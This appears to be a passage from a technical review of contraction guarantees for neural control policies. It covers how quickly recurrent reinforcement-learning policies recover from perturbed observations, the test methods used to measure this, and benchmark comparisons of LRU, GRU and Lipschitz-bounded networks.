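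On a simulated planar aircraft, CARL's cumulative tracking error was 7.5, compared with 12.7 for the same reinforcement learning algorithm with plain distance in the reward. On a simulated car, CARL's error was 1.07 and an earlier contraction method's was 1.06. When the model was learned from a small, narrow dataset, the earlier method's error on the car rose to 10.8, while CARL's rose only to 1.47. On a small wheeled robot started from five different positions, CARL tracked the path best and the earlier method failed completely. The starting positions were off the path, so these tests measure recovery from displacement rather than from a false observation.

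*ContractionPPO* (Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2026) extends PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, by training a metric alongside a walking robot's policy. The metric network uses the full simulated state during training, while the policy uses only what the real robot can measure. Training adds a penalty wherever a sampled state violates the contraction condition.

The claimed certification covers only the region of states explored in training, and only if the robot never leaves that region. The inequality that should extend the check from sampled states to the whole region also has the wrong sign in front of the contraction rate. As printed, it would certify a system that never moves, even though the distance between two states in such a system never shrinks. The check therefore applies only at the sampled states, which is useful evidence but does not prove contraction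 across the region.

The robot's task was a handstand on a moving platform. The paper's table shows a failure rate of 0% over 2,500 episodes, compared with 99% for ordinary PPO, but its text gives 10% and 89%. The improvement is large either way. A real robot also stayed within a circle of radius 0.8 metres in winds of up to 9.6 metres per second, which it had not encountered in training.

Such methods can account for false observations by treating them as disturbances, because an observation error changes the action, which changes the forces on the robot. If distances between trajectories shrink at rate r per second with overshoot K, a lasting disturbance of size d moves the state at most Kd/r from its undisturbed path. K again depends on how widely the metric's eigenvalues range. CARL allows them to range from 0.1 to 10, so K can be as high as 10, which adds 4.6 seconds to the recovery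 bound when r = 0.5.

This covers the whole effect of a false observation only if the policy has no memory, as in both papers. For a recurrent policy, the metric would have to include the hidden state, because an error stored there can disturb the robot again after it has returned to its path.

In a third approach, based on imitation learning, a contracting network generates the motion itself. Abyaneh, Boroujeni and colleagues combine RENs with invertible layers to learn motions from expert demonstrations in *Contractive Dynamical Imitation Policies for Efficient Out-of-Sample Recovery* (2025). The network contracts for every parameter value, so all planned motions converge after a perturbation, including those that start where the expert never went. They report large improvements in such regions for simulated manipulation and navigation. The guarantee covers only the planned motion, so a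 lower-level controller still has to make the robot follow it.

### Checking a loop after training

A builder can test the whole loop after the policy is trained. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) provides tests for a loop with a linear environment, a trained feedforward network and an uncertain component, such as an actuator whose strength is known only approximately. The tests can show that any two runs converge, and they give a Lipschitz bound from the disturbances to a chosen output.

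The most precise test describes every neuron in a single matrix inequality, which becomes too large for deep networks. The small-gain test represents the whole network with one Lipschitz constant, which takes little compute but ignores how the network and the environment interact. Wang and colleagues developed a reduced test that accounts for much of this interaction, and the size of its main inequalities depends only on the last two layers. The table gives the best bound found with each test; smaller is better.

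| Test | Spacecraft docking | One-variable system, 20-layer network | One-variable system, 5,000-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every neuron | 1.15 | 6.48 | Out of memory |
| Reduced test | 1.23 | 6.51 | 6.92 |
| Small gain | 1.79 | 7.40 | 7.61 |

In the docking example, a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons corrects a standard linear controller, and each thruster may be up to 5% stronger or weaker than expected. The bound limits how much a disturbance in thrust can change the position and velocity. The small-gain bound is more than 50% larger than the bound from the most precise test, while the bound from the reduced test is about 7% larger.

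If the loop passes the test, two runs approach each other but need not settle. Wang and colleagues construct a system that passes although its state never comes to rest. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so estimating a recovery time requires further analysis. If the reduced test finds no certificate, the loop may still be stable, because the search can miss a solution that exists.

In the docking study, the disturbance acts on the thrusters, but the equations also allow a disturbance at the network's input, so the same test can bound the effect of observation perturbations. The test could also cover some recurrent policies, such as an R2DN, if the builder treats the linear memory as part of the environment and only the feedforward part as the network. Passing the test would then show that the environment's state and the hidden state converge together, as long as the environment is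 linear apart from the uncertain component.

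## Measuring how long a trained policy remembers a perturbation

The builder can measure recovery directly when a policy has no certificate or has one too loose to plan with, like the LSTM bound that was 22 times the measured recovery time. The measurement takes two tests, because the effect of a false observation can persist in the network, the environment or both.

### Replaying a recorded episode

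The first test leaves the environment out.

1. Run the policy without perturbations and save every input to the network, along with the hidden states and actions.
2. Feed the saved inputs back to the network from the same initial hidden state. Any difference from the saved hidden states is rounding error, and the tolerance has to be larger than that.
3. Replay the episode again with a burst of perturbed observations at steps s to s+m−1 and the saved observations everywhere else.
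4. From step s+m onwards, record |h′(t) − h(t)| and |a′(t) − a(t)|. The recovery time is the number of clean steps after which the action difference stays within tolerance until the recording ends. If it never does, report "more than N", where N is the number of clean steps that were left.
5. Repeat with other episodes, starting steps, burst lengths and sizes.

After the burst, both runs receive the same inputs, so any remaining difference comes from the hidden state, as in the definition of contraction. The slope of ln|h′(t) − h(t)| against t estimates ln λ, though only for these inputs and this burst.

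Many recurrent policies receive their own previous action as an input. The replay must supply the saved action, because otherwise a wrong action enters the network as a new perturbation. For discrete actions, comparing the action scores is better than comparing the chosen actions, which can match for hundreds of steps while the error persists.

Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, ran such replays on policies for simple video games. When they added noise to a single frame of a pole-balancing episode, the Q-values changed enough to alter the chosen action 50 and 100 steps later. The image encoder might have caused this by handling noisy images poorly, so they also shuffled the first few frames of some episodes. Each frame was then familiar and only the order was wrong, but later decisions still changed.

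One study used gradients to measure how strongly each past frame affects the final Q-values. In the fully observed versions of its games, the current frame contains everything the policy needs, so old frames should have no influence. But frames from the first two-thirds of an episode had a significant influence in every game, even though the policy could bypass its memory. The gradient method takes less compute than a separate replay for each frame, but it measures only the effect of tiny changes and would miss an error large enough to flip a latched memory state.

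The policy in the 50- and 100-step examples used an LRU, a linear state-space layer that contracts by construction, although training can push λ arbitrarily close to 1. Wang and colleagues found similar effects with a GRU, but they give examples rather than the share of episodes affected.

### Repeating the test in the live environment

The live test runs two copies of the environment and policy from the same state with the same random seeds. One copy receives perturbed observations during the burst, and each policy then acts on its own environment. The test records the differences in environment state and reward, as well as in hidden state and action.

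A shared seed may not give the two copies the same noise. If a wrong action makes the simulator draw one extra random number, all later draws shift. Giving each random event at each time step its own seed prevents this. The tester can't repeat the noise on a physical robot, so they have to compare many runs with the burst against many without it.

The two tests together help to locate the problem:

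| Replay | Live run | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers | Recovers | The network and the loop both forget this burst |
| Recovers | Does not recover | Wrong actions left the environment in a state from which the policy does not return |
| Does not recover | Recovers | Later observations correct the hidden state, as in the integral controller described earlier |
| Does not recover | Does not recover | The network keeps the error and the loop does not correct it |

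### Searching for the worst burst

Testing with random bursts underestimates what an adversary can do. In the leaky memory with λ = 0.9, ten errors of size 0.1 with random signs typically leave a deviation of about 0.21, which takes about 30 clean steps to fall below 0.01. If all ten errors have the same sign, the deviation takes 40 steps.

In a replay, the tester can differentiate through the network and search for a bad burst by gradient ascent. Choose a number of clean steps n and maximize

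J(δ) = |a′(s+m+n) − a(s+m+n)|²

over the perturbations δ(s), …, δ(s+m−1). After each ascent step, scale any perturbation larger than ε back to size ε. The search has to start from a random burst, because J and its gradient are both zero when there is no perturbation. If the deviation it finds exceeds the tolerance, the worst recovery time is longer than n, and the tester can try a larger n.

As in the F-16 test, the search may miss the worst case, so it gives a lower bound on recovery time, while a certificate gives an upper bound. If the search finds a recovery time of 38 steps and the certificate guarantees recovery within 44, the worst case lies in that narrow range. If the figures are 6 and 130, either the search is weak or the certificate is loose, and the tester should try more starting points and a better P. A search result above the certificate's bound points to a mistake, such as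 treating a contraction rate for the squared distance as the rate for the distance itself.

The two bounds should also cover the same inputs. A certificate holds for every input sequence, while a search around recorded episodes covers only inputs near those episodes. Revay and colleagues searched over the underlying input sequence and the initial state as well as the perturbation, which gives a fairer comparison with the REN bounds reported earlier.

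Most simulators are not differentiable, so a live search needs another method, such as training the adversary. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) reports that its attack is significantly stronger than many existing ones. If the environment is a fully specified model with finitely many states and the policy has finite memory, *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* gives a way to calculate the worst-case reward without a search, but not the recovery time. It lets the sensor's errors depend on the policy's current memory state and proves that an adversary that remembers the whole history could not reduce the reward further.

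### Lyapunov exponents, and what an average hides

The largest Lyapunov exponent summarizes a run in one number. For a tiny initial difference Δ(0) and a long time t, it is approximately

(1/t) ln(|Δ(t)|/|Δ(0)|).

An exponent of −0.105 means that differences shrink by about 10% per step on average. *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs* (Vogt and Shlizerman, 2020) computes these exponents for networks driven by data. *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (2021) points out that the same terms appear in the gradients used for training, which makes the calculation convenient.

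Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the exponent of the whole control loop. They changed the state of a simulated body by 0.0001 and followed the difference for 1,000 steps, rescaling it every ten steps to keep it small. They did this from 20 starting states for each trained policy. On the walking and running tasks, all three learning algorithms produced positive exponents. High average reward is no evidence that a loop forgets a perturbation. Dreamer V3, an algorithm with a recurrent model of its environment, earned 973 of 1,000 possible points for keeping a two-legged walker upright, yet its exponent was 0.169. At that rate, a difference doubles about every four steps and grows from 0.0001 to 1 in about 55 steps.

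Adding a training penalty on the spread between several futures predicted by the model lowered the walker's exponent to 0.065 while reducing its reward only to 962. The exponent was still positive in six of the seven tasks. But with noise on every observation, the penalized policies did better than the originals in four of six tasks and about equally well in the other two.

A negative exponent can also mislead. Suppose a network multiplies differences by 0.9 on 980 of 1,000 steps and by 2 on the other 20, which come in a row. The exponent is about −0.089, but a perturbation just before those 20 steps can grow about a millionfold if it stays small enough for the linear estimate to hold. It then takes another 132 steps to shrink to its original size. The exponent doesn't measure the overshoot K, so the tester should also report the largest growth over any stretch of the run.

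Li and colleagues average the logarithm of the step-to-step growth in the separation between two runs over 1,000 steps. The intermediate terms cancel, so the average depends only on the first and last separations. A 500-step excursion therefore does not affect the result if the two runs have come back together by the end.

### Limit cycles in trained policies

The negative exponents in the first section come from the study by Li and colleagues, which is also the most detailed look at how trained recurrent policies respond to disturbances. They trained plain recurrent networks, GRUs and Mamba models on 10-by-10 mazes, where the policy saw only a 3-by-3 window, and on Procgen, a suite of video games with randomly generated levels. Each policy had several attempts at the same maze or level, and it kept its hidden state when the environment was reset between attempts.

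Once a policy had found a good route, it kept repeating that route, and its hidden state settled into a closed loop. The researchers interpret this as a *limit cycle*, a repeating path to which nearby states return. After one circuit, the hidden state was typically within about 0.00001 of where it had started.

Li and colleagues tested whether the loops were stable by adding Gaussian noise to the hidden state at one step, with several random draws for each maze or level. In the mazes and many of the games, the hidden state briefly left the loop and then returned to it. In two games, Bossfight and Bigfish, it wandered for much longer, though some runs partly settled again, including those on level seed 34 of Bossfight and seed 122 of Bigfish. Li and colleagues suggest that the moving enemies, projectiles and fish in these games prevent the short, repeating pattern of observations that brings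 the hidden state back to its loop in other environments.

The study does not report how many runs returned, how long they took or how large the noise was. Its plots show only the main directions in which the unperturbed loop varies, so they would not reveal a lasting error in another direction. Gaussian noise is also a mild test, because in a hidden state with 256 components its typical size in any one direction is a sixteenth of its total length, whereas a false cue may push the state straight towards a different memory.

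Another experiment in the study reveals more about contraction. The researchers started a GRU policy from 100,000 random hidden states and gave each the same repeating observations for 1,000 steps. The states settled on many different loops, most of which produced wrong actions, whereas a contracting network would have brought them all to a single loop. This amounts to a replay test with very large perturbations, which the network failed. The study doesn't establish whether a false observation could push the policy into one of the wrong loops. In live use, the wrong actions would also change the observations, which might move the policy out of such a loop.

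Recovery may then require learning the route again. A maze policy typically needed about 250 steps to explore and settle, but only about 50 when the researchers gave it a hidden state from a completed search. Randomizing the few directions that encode the route removed this advantage. A perturbation that erased the route could therefore add about 200 steps of new exploration, and a contraction rate does not describe this delay.

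### If trained policies already forget, why pay for a guarantee?

These results raise an objection to building contraction into a network. The earlier sections reported that stability constraints reduced accuracy, and ordinary training often seems to produce forgetting without them. The trained policies in the limit-cycle study had negative exponents, and Miller and Hardt found that LSTM language models can fail a stability condition and still be stable on their own data. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* even reports that giving a policy memory, through an LSTM, can make it more robust to attacks.

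But an adversary doesn't have to choose inputs that resemble the data. *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks* (Ceni, Ashwin and colleagues, 2020) counts how many different stable responses a network has to one input sequence, and shows that this number can change with the input while the weights stay the same. The latch tanh(2h + x) is a simple case. Its two resting states, 1.92 apart, come within about 0.0001 of each other in two steps if every observation is 3, but never meet if every observation is zero. A test with observations of 3 would suggest that the latch forgets almost instantly.

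Only part of the reply has strong evidence. The 100,000-state experiment shows that a trained policy can have many lasting responses to the same observations, and the replays by Wang and colleagues show that one bad frame can change decisions long afterwards. But none of these studies trains a contracting and an unconstrained policy on the same task and searches for the burst with the longest recovery, so it is unknown how much protection the guarantee adds in practice. The LRU result also suggests that a guarantee without a limit on λ may add very little.

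For random faults, testing may be enough. If 300 independent bursts, drawn from the faults expected in use, all recover within the required time, the true failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. This bound does not apply to an adversary, who will search for bursts from which the policy recovers too slowly. A policy facing an adversary needs a certificate with a stated rate, or at least a thorough search for the worst burst and clipped observations.

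### False readings

Several common mistakes make a policy seem to forget faster than it does.

- **Saturated units.** A tanh unit near 1 or −1 barely responds to small changes, so small perturbations vanish and gradient ascent has almost nothing to follow. Ceni and colleagues prove that sufficiently large inputs generally force a network into a single response for this reason. The tester should repeat the replay with weak observations after the burst and include bursts at the limits of the sensor's range.
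- **Averages over seeds.** If nine training seeds recover in 10 steps and the tenth never does, the median is still 10. Young and Pugeault report interquartile averages, which leave out the highest and lowest quarter of the results. That suits a description of typical behaviour, but a safety test needs the worst result for each seed and the number of runs that did not recover.
- **Perturbations that are too small.** As with the latch, they may never push the hidden state out of the region from which it returns, so the test should cover every size the sensor can produce.
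- **Episodes shorter than the memory.** Suppose 99% of an error halves at each step while the other 1% shrinks by only 0.1% per step. The first five steps suggest that the error will fall to a thousandth of its original size in 10 steps, but it takes about 2,300. *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) finds that LSTMs develop such slow components when their forget gates stay close to 1. If the deployed policy runs for longer than its training episodes without a reset, the recordings have to be longer too.

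## Comparing performance on tasks that need long memory

A contraction guarantee limits what a network can store, so the loss in performance should be clearest on tasks that depend on old observations. Researchers have compared constrained and unconstrained networks on text, music, images and simple games, but few of these comparisons isolate the effect of the guarantee.

### What a fair comparison requires

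The two networks should have about the same number of parameters. The experimenter should tune each one separately, because settings chosen only for the unconstrained network can make the constrained one look worse than it is.

The task must also need memory, and many tasks that seem to need it don't. *POPGym* (Morad, Kortvelesy and colleagues, 2023) introduced 15 partially observable tasks and tested 13 kinds of network on them. A network without memory scored highest on almost all the maze tasks. A memoryless network that also received the current step number came close to solving the easy version of a pole-balancing task with hidden positions. If a constrained network matches an unconstrained one on tasks like these, the result doesn't show how well either one remembers.

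POPGym Arcade, the set of video games that Wang and colleagues used for the replays described earlier, specifies how much history each game's reward depends on. This is a fixed number of steps in Breakout, but it grows with the episode in Battleship. Each game has a version that shows everything and a version that hides part of the state. The *observability gap* is the drop in score from the fully visible version to the partly hidden one. Suppose networks A and B both score 0.6 when part of the state is hidden, but A scores 0.9 and B scores 0.7 when everything is visible. The gap is 0.3 for A and 0.1 for B, so B's memory makes up for more of the missing information, although the usual comparison would rate them equal. In two of the games, larger memory models tended to have a smaller gap but to perform worse, relative to a memoryless policy, when everything was visible.

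Comparing robustness requires each trained network's scores on clean and perturbed observations, and its certified λ and K. The certified values are needed because the effect of a perturbation on a contracting network can have a half-life of anywhere from a few steps to many thousands.

### Miller and Hardt's tests on text and music

In experiments published in 2018, Miller and Hardt came close to isolating the effect of the stability constraint. They trained a simple recurrent network and an LSTM on four tasks, using a grid search to choose settings that suited the unconstrained networks. They then trained both again with the same settings, but after every gradient step they moved the weights back into a set that keeps the network stable.

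| Task and measure | Simple network, unconstrained | Simple network, stable | LSTM, unconstrained | LSTM, stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach chorales, negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Labelling words in airline queries, F1 score (higher is better) | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Next word, Wikitext-2, perplexity (lower is better) | 146.7 | 143.5 | 95.7 | 113.2 |
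| Next character, Penn Treebank, bits per character (lower is better) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

Making the simple recurrent network stable cost it almost no accuracy on most tasks and slightly improved its results on Wikitext-2. The LSTM's performance changed little on music and airline queries but was clearly worse on text prediction. Its perplexity on Wikitext-2, roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between, rose by 18%. That is about 4% more bits per word, compared with about 36% more bits per character on Penn Treebank, where the stable LSTM did no better than the stable simple network.

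The limits that Miller and Hardt imposed help explain the size of the loss. No forget gate could exceed 0.64, so a cell keeps at most 1.2% of its content after ten steps unless the rest of the network feeds it back. Putting all their limits into the two-by-two test for LSTMs, with distance measured by the largest component, gives a certified λ of about 0.94. That is a half-life of about 11 steps, which covers 11 words in the word model but only about two in the character model. This may be why the character model's performance fell more.

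Short memory may not fully explain the stable LSTM's worse performance, because the same limits also keep the forget gate between 0.36 and 0.64. At those values, the model can't clear a cell in one step or hold it unchanged, so it loses much of the advantage of having a gate. Retuning might also have recovered some of the lost performance.

### Whether the unconstrained LSTMs were already stable

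Miller and Hardt argue that the gap on text greatly overstates how much performance is lost by requiring stability. Their stability condition must hold for every input and every pair of hidden states, but a language model receives only text. They therefore measured stability on inputs from the training set, using gradient ascent from 20 random starting points to find the two hidden states whose distance grew most. After about 80 successive updates of the character model, or about 100 of the word model, even the worst pair they found was closer together than at the start.

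This evidence suggests that an LSTM can reach a perplexity of 95.7 and still forget its initial state on ordinary text. The performance gap may therefore come from requiring stability for all inputs through a strict sufficient condition, and a less conservative certificate might narrow it. But the only LSTM in the experiment with a stability guarantee had a perplexity of 113.2.

The measurement is also much weaker than a certificate because it is only a search of recorded data, and it doesn't show that differences shrink at a useful rate. If 80 updates shrink a difference by only 10%, the average λ is about 0.9987 and the half-life is more than 500 updates.

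Long memory had little chance to affect the results of these tests. Training passed gradients back through only 35 words or 150 characters, and lengthening this window helped the unconstrained networks little. Instability did improve the scores of unconstrained networks trained on very short windows of the chorales. A single update in these networks could magnify a difference between states about 3.5 times. With longer windows, the factor fell to about 1.5 and the advantage disappeared.

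### Images read one pixel at a time

Sequential image tasks are longer. The network receives one pixel per step, 784 for an MNIST digit and 1,024 for a CIFAR-10 photograph, and then classifies the image. In permuted MNIST, the pixels of every image arrive in the same random order. *Behavior quantification as the missing link between fields* (2023) explains that researchers often test provably stable networks on sequential image tasks because stability should, in theory, limit how well a network combines information over long periods.

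Kozachkov and colleagues listed published results alongside those of their contracting assembly, the Sparse Combo Net. The table gives the best test accuracy for a selection of networks.

| Network | Stability guarantee | Parameters | Permuted MNIST | Sequential CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | No | 68,000 | 92.7% | 59.7% |
| Sparse Combo Net | Yes | 130,000 | 96.9% | 65.7% |
| Lipschitz RNN | Yes | 134,000 | 96.3% | 64.2% |
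| Transformer | No | 500,000 | 97.9% | 62.2% |
| Trellis network | No | 8 million | 98.1% | 73.4% |
| S4, a state-space model | No | 7.9 million | 98.7% | 91.1% |

A small network can have a stability guarantee and still achieve good accuracy. The Sparse Combo Net scored higher than the LSTM on both tasks, although it had about twice as many parameters. Its lead over the Lipschitz RNN on CIFAR-10 is less certain, because ten runs of the Sparse Combo Net ranged from 63.7% to 65.7%.

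S4 scored 25 percentage points higher on CIFAR-10 with about 60 times as many parameters. Size can't explain the whole difference, since the Trellis network is just as large and reached only 73.4%. But we can't tell from the table how much of S4's lead would remain with a stability guarantee, because nobody trained the same network with and without one. These results date from 2022 or earlier, so they don't describe the best current models.

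Contracting networks can also perform very differently from one another. Kozachkov and colleagues built a second version with trainable modules, limiting their singular values to keep them stable. It levelled off at about 95% on permuted MNIST and never reached 55% on CIFAR-10 in early experiments. The version with fixed, sparse random modules did much better. A low score for one contracting network may therefore reflect how its designers enforced contraction.

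Barbara and colleagues followed a similar procedure for RENs and R2DNs, with about 130,000 parameters and three random seeds per network. Their experiment helps in choosing between a REN and an R2DN, but they plot the accuracies as training curves without listing values that could be compared with the table. They leave the comparison with other architectures to future work.

### Why one pass over an image is a partial test

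A network can classify an image without remembering any particular pixel. In permuted MNIST, the last 200 of the 784 pixels are a random quarter of the image, which may be enough to recognize many digits, so a network that forgets everything older than 200 steps could still score well. If a leaky memory decays by a factor of λ at each step, the first pixel has 0.04% of the weight of the last when λ = 0.99, and 46% when λ = 0.999. We can't tell from the accuracy which of these memories a network has.

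An experimenter could measure how much memory a trained network uses by giving it only the last k pixels and increasing k until the accuracy stops improving. If that happens at k = 200, the network uses about 200 steps of memory, however long the sequence is.

The image task also lacks much of what makes memory difficult for a policy. The network produces one output, at a known time, and that output doesn't affect its later inputs. A policy may have to retain one cue for an unknown period while unrelated observations arrive, and it has to learn from rewards which observations to keep.

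### Memory benchmarks in reinforcement learning

In the 2023 POPGym tests, the GRU had the best average score, 0.349. Scores range from −1 to 1, and on some tasks even a perfect policy would average less than 1. The LSTM scored 0.255 and a simple recurrent network scored 0.249. A state-space model called S4D scored −0.180, lower than a network without memory, which scored 0.067. Morad and colleagues report that S4D often crashed because its weights exploded, so its score reflects training problems at least as much as memory.

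State-space policies soon did better. *Structured State Space Models for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compared a policy based on S5, another state-space model, with a GRU on POPGym tasks. The GRU appeared to overfit to the length of its training episodes, while S5 continued to perform well. This matters for policies that must run for longer than they did in training.

*Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* (Wang, He and Jin, 2026) provides the most useful recent data. It compares a GRU, which has no stability constraint, with an LRU, the linear layer mentioned earlier, whose formula keeps every eigenvalue inside the unit circle. It also tests frozen versions, in which the recurrent weights keep their random initial values and only the rest of the policy learns.

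| Benchmark | LRU | Frozen LRU | GRU | Frozen GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of one bit: longest delay with 100% success | 512 steps | 256 steps | 128 steps | 128 steps |
| POPGym, mean of 18 settings | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| POPGym Arcade, mean of 4 games | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Simulated robots with positions or velocities hidden, mean of 7 settings | 832 | 792 | 843 | 773 |

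In the recall task, the policy observes one bit, then only zeros, and has to report the bit at the end. The LRU succeeded at delays four times as long as the GRU did, even though the LRU must gradually lose the bit and the GRU could in principle hold it forever. So the longest delay a trained network can handle can depend more on the solution gradient descent finds than on the limits of the architecture.

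Success at 512 steps is possible even if the bit has become weak. With λ = 0.99, only 0.6% of it would remain, but nothing else enters the memory during the delay, and a normalization layer after the LRU can magnify a weak signal. As with the leaky memory in the earlier cue example, this would also magnify small errors.

### What eigenvalues below 1 cost

Performance differs greatly between tasks, which the averages do not show. In *RepeatPrevious*, the policy receives one of four values at every step and must output the value from k steps earlier. In *RepeatFirst*, the first value comes with a "remember" signal, and the policy must keep outputting that value while further random values arrive.

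| Task and difficulty | LRU | GRU | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepeatPrevious, easy | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.36 |
| RepeatPrevious, medium | 1.00 | −0.39 | −0.51 |
| RepeatPrevious, hard | −0.23 | −0.48 | −0.50 |
| RepeatFirst, easy | 1.02 | 1.02 | −0.54 |
| RepeatFirst, medium | −0.50 | 0.66 | −0.50 |
| RepeatFirst, hard | −0.59 | −0.49 | −0.58 |

At medium difficulty, the LRU solves RepeatPrevious and completely fails RepeatFirst, while the GRU does the opposite, though less consistently. Which network has the higher overall mean depends on these two settings. Without medium RepeatPrevious, the mean over the other 17 settings would be 0.43 for the LRU and 0.48 for the GRU, whereas without medium RepeatFirst it would be 0.52 for the LRU and 0.42 for the GRU.

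The pattern fits the earlier analysis. RepeatPrevious needs only a finite window, which a contracting network can provide, and the LRU's rotating memories can encode how old each value is. RepeatFirst requires the network to retain the first value while many others arrive, but a decaying linear memory gives later values more weight.

But we can't attribute the failure on RepeatFirst to eigenvalues below 1 alone. Even with an eigenvalue of exactly 1, the memory would be a running sum in which the first value counts no more than any other. The linear memory lacks a gate that keeps out values without the "remember" signal. The GRU has one, so the two networks differ in gating as well as in stability. A selective state-space layer with bounded timescales has a gate and still contracts, so testing one would help separate the two causes.

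RepeatFirst also has a loophole. The correct answer is the same at every step, and the policies in these runs received their own previous action as an input, so a policy that has answered correctly once can copy its last action. Contraction doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to runs with the same inputs, and the previous action is one of those inputs. A contracting policy can therefore store a bit by feeding its output back as input, though a single wrong action could change that bit permanently. The one-bit recall test doesn't have this loophole because its policies received only the observation.

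Freezing the LRU may provide a known rate with little loss of performance. Its eigenvalues never change, so a builder can calculate λ for each memory layer before training and choose an initialization that meets the required recovery time, although stacking layers still adds overshoot. In tests by Wang and colleagues, freezing did not reduce average performance in POPGym, but it reduced the return on the simulated robots by about 5%. The frozen version scored higher on POPGym Arcade. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the frozen networks used a different learning rate in POPGym. It also doesn't test how far the builder could lower λ before performance falls.

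### Lipschitz-bounded policies on a pendulum and Pong

In *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024) trained feedforward policies, which have no memory, with a prescribed γ to swing up a pendulum and play the video game Pong. They report clean and perturbed scores side by side.

On the pendulum, a bounded policy with γ = 4 earned a reward of −157, compared with −153 for an unconstrained one. With a 0.1-second measurement delay or a small adversarial attack, the unconstrained policy could no longer hold the pendulum upright, while the bounded policy still could, with minor oscillations under attack. Lowering γ to 3 reduced performance, probably because swinging up a pendulum requires some abrupt changes in torque.

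A perfect score in Pong is 21. Each attack perturbs the image to change the policy's action as much as possible, within a limit on the perturbation's Euclidean length. The table gives each policy's score without perturbation and the smallest perturbation that made it lose on average.

| Policy | Clean score | Random noise needed to beat it | Attack needed to beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 20.1 | 18.7 | 19.5 |
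| Spectral normalization, γ = 20 | −18.7 | Loses without noise | Loses without attack |
| Sandwich layers, γ = 20 | 20.2 | 30.8 | 99.2 |
| Sandwich layers, γ = 10 | 19.5 | 35.0 | More than 200 |
| Sandwich layers, γ = 5 | 17.5 | 33.4 | 183 |

Two policies with the same certified γ of 20 are at almost opposite ends of the scale. *Spectral normalization* divides each layer's weights by their largest singular value, so the network's true sensitivity is usually far below the certified bound. *Sandwich layers* use a less conservative formula that allows many more networks for the same γ. Building an R2DN involves the same choice, because its feedforward part must have a Lipschitz constant of 1. Barbara and colleagues used Sandwich layers for this part in their tests.

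The choice of γ had a smaller effect. With Sandwich layers, reducing γ from 20 to 10 lowered the clean score by less than one point and at least doubled the size of the attack needed. Reducing it further to 5 lowered the clean score again without improving robustness, although those policies may not have finished training.

The experiment measures how well these policies resist perturbations while they last. Because none of the policies is recurrent, it does not show how quickly a hidden state recovers or how much limiting memory reduces performance.

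### The missing comparison under perturbed observations

None of these studies compares certified contracting policies with unconstrained ones on a memory benchmark with perturbed observations while reporting the contraction rate and measuring the recovery time. So we can't tell from them whether the contraction guarantee improves reward on such benchmarks, or by how much.

POPGym's noisy pole-balancing task, which adds random noise to every observation, comes close to testing whether a network forgets perturbed observations. The LRU scored 0.99, 0.66 and 0.42 on the three difficulty levels, and the GRU scored 0.99, 0.67 and 0.41. But both networks trained with the same kind of noise, so the task measures how well they learned to filter it. It doesn't test how they recover from an unexpected fault that ends after a few steps, and neither did the earlier cart-pole comparison with an LSTM.

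RepeatPrevious would suit the missing experiment well because the correct answer depends only on the value from k steps earlier. Once more than k clean steps have followed a fault, the correct answer no longer depends on any perturbed observation. If a policy that answered correctly before the fault is still wrong after that point, the fault must still be affecting its hidden state or the previous actions it receives. An experimenter could train the same LRU with and without a cap on its eigenvalues, along with a GRU of equal size, then search for the short burst of perturbations that harms each one most. Removing the previous action from the inputs would leave the hidden state as the only place where the error could persist.
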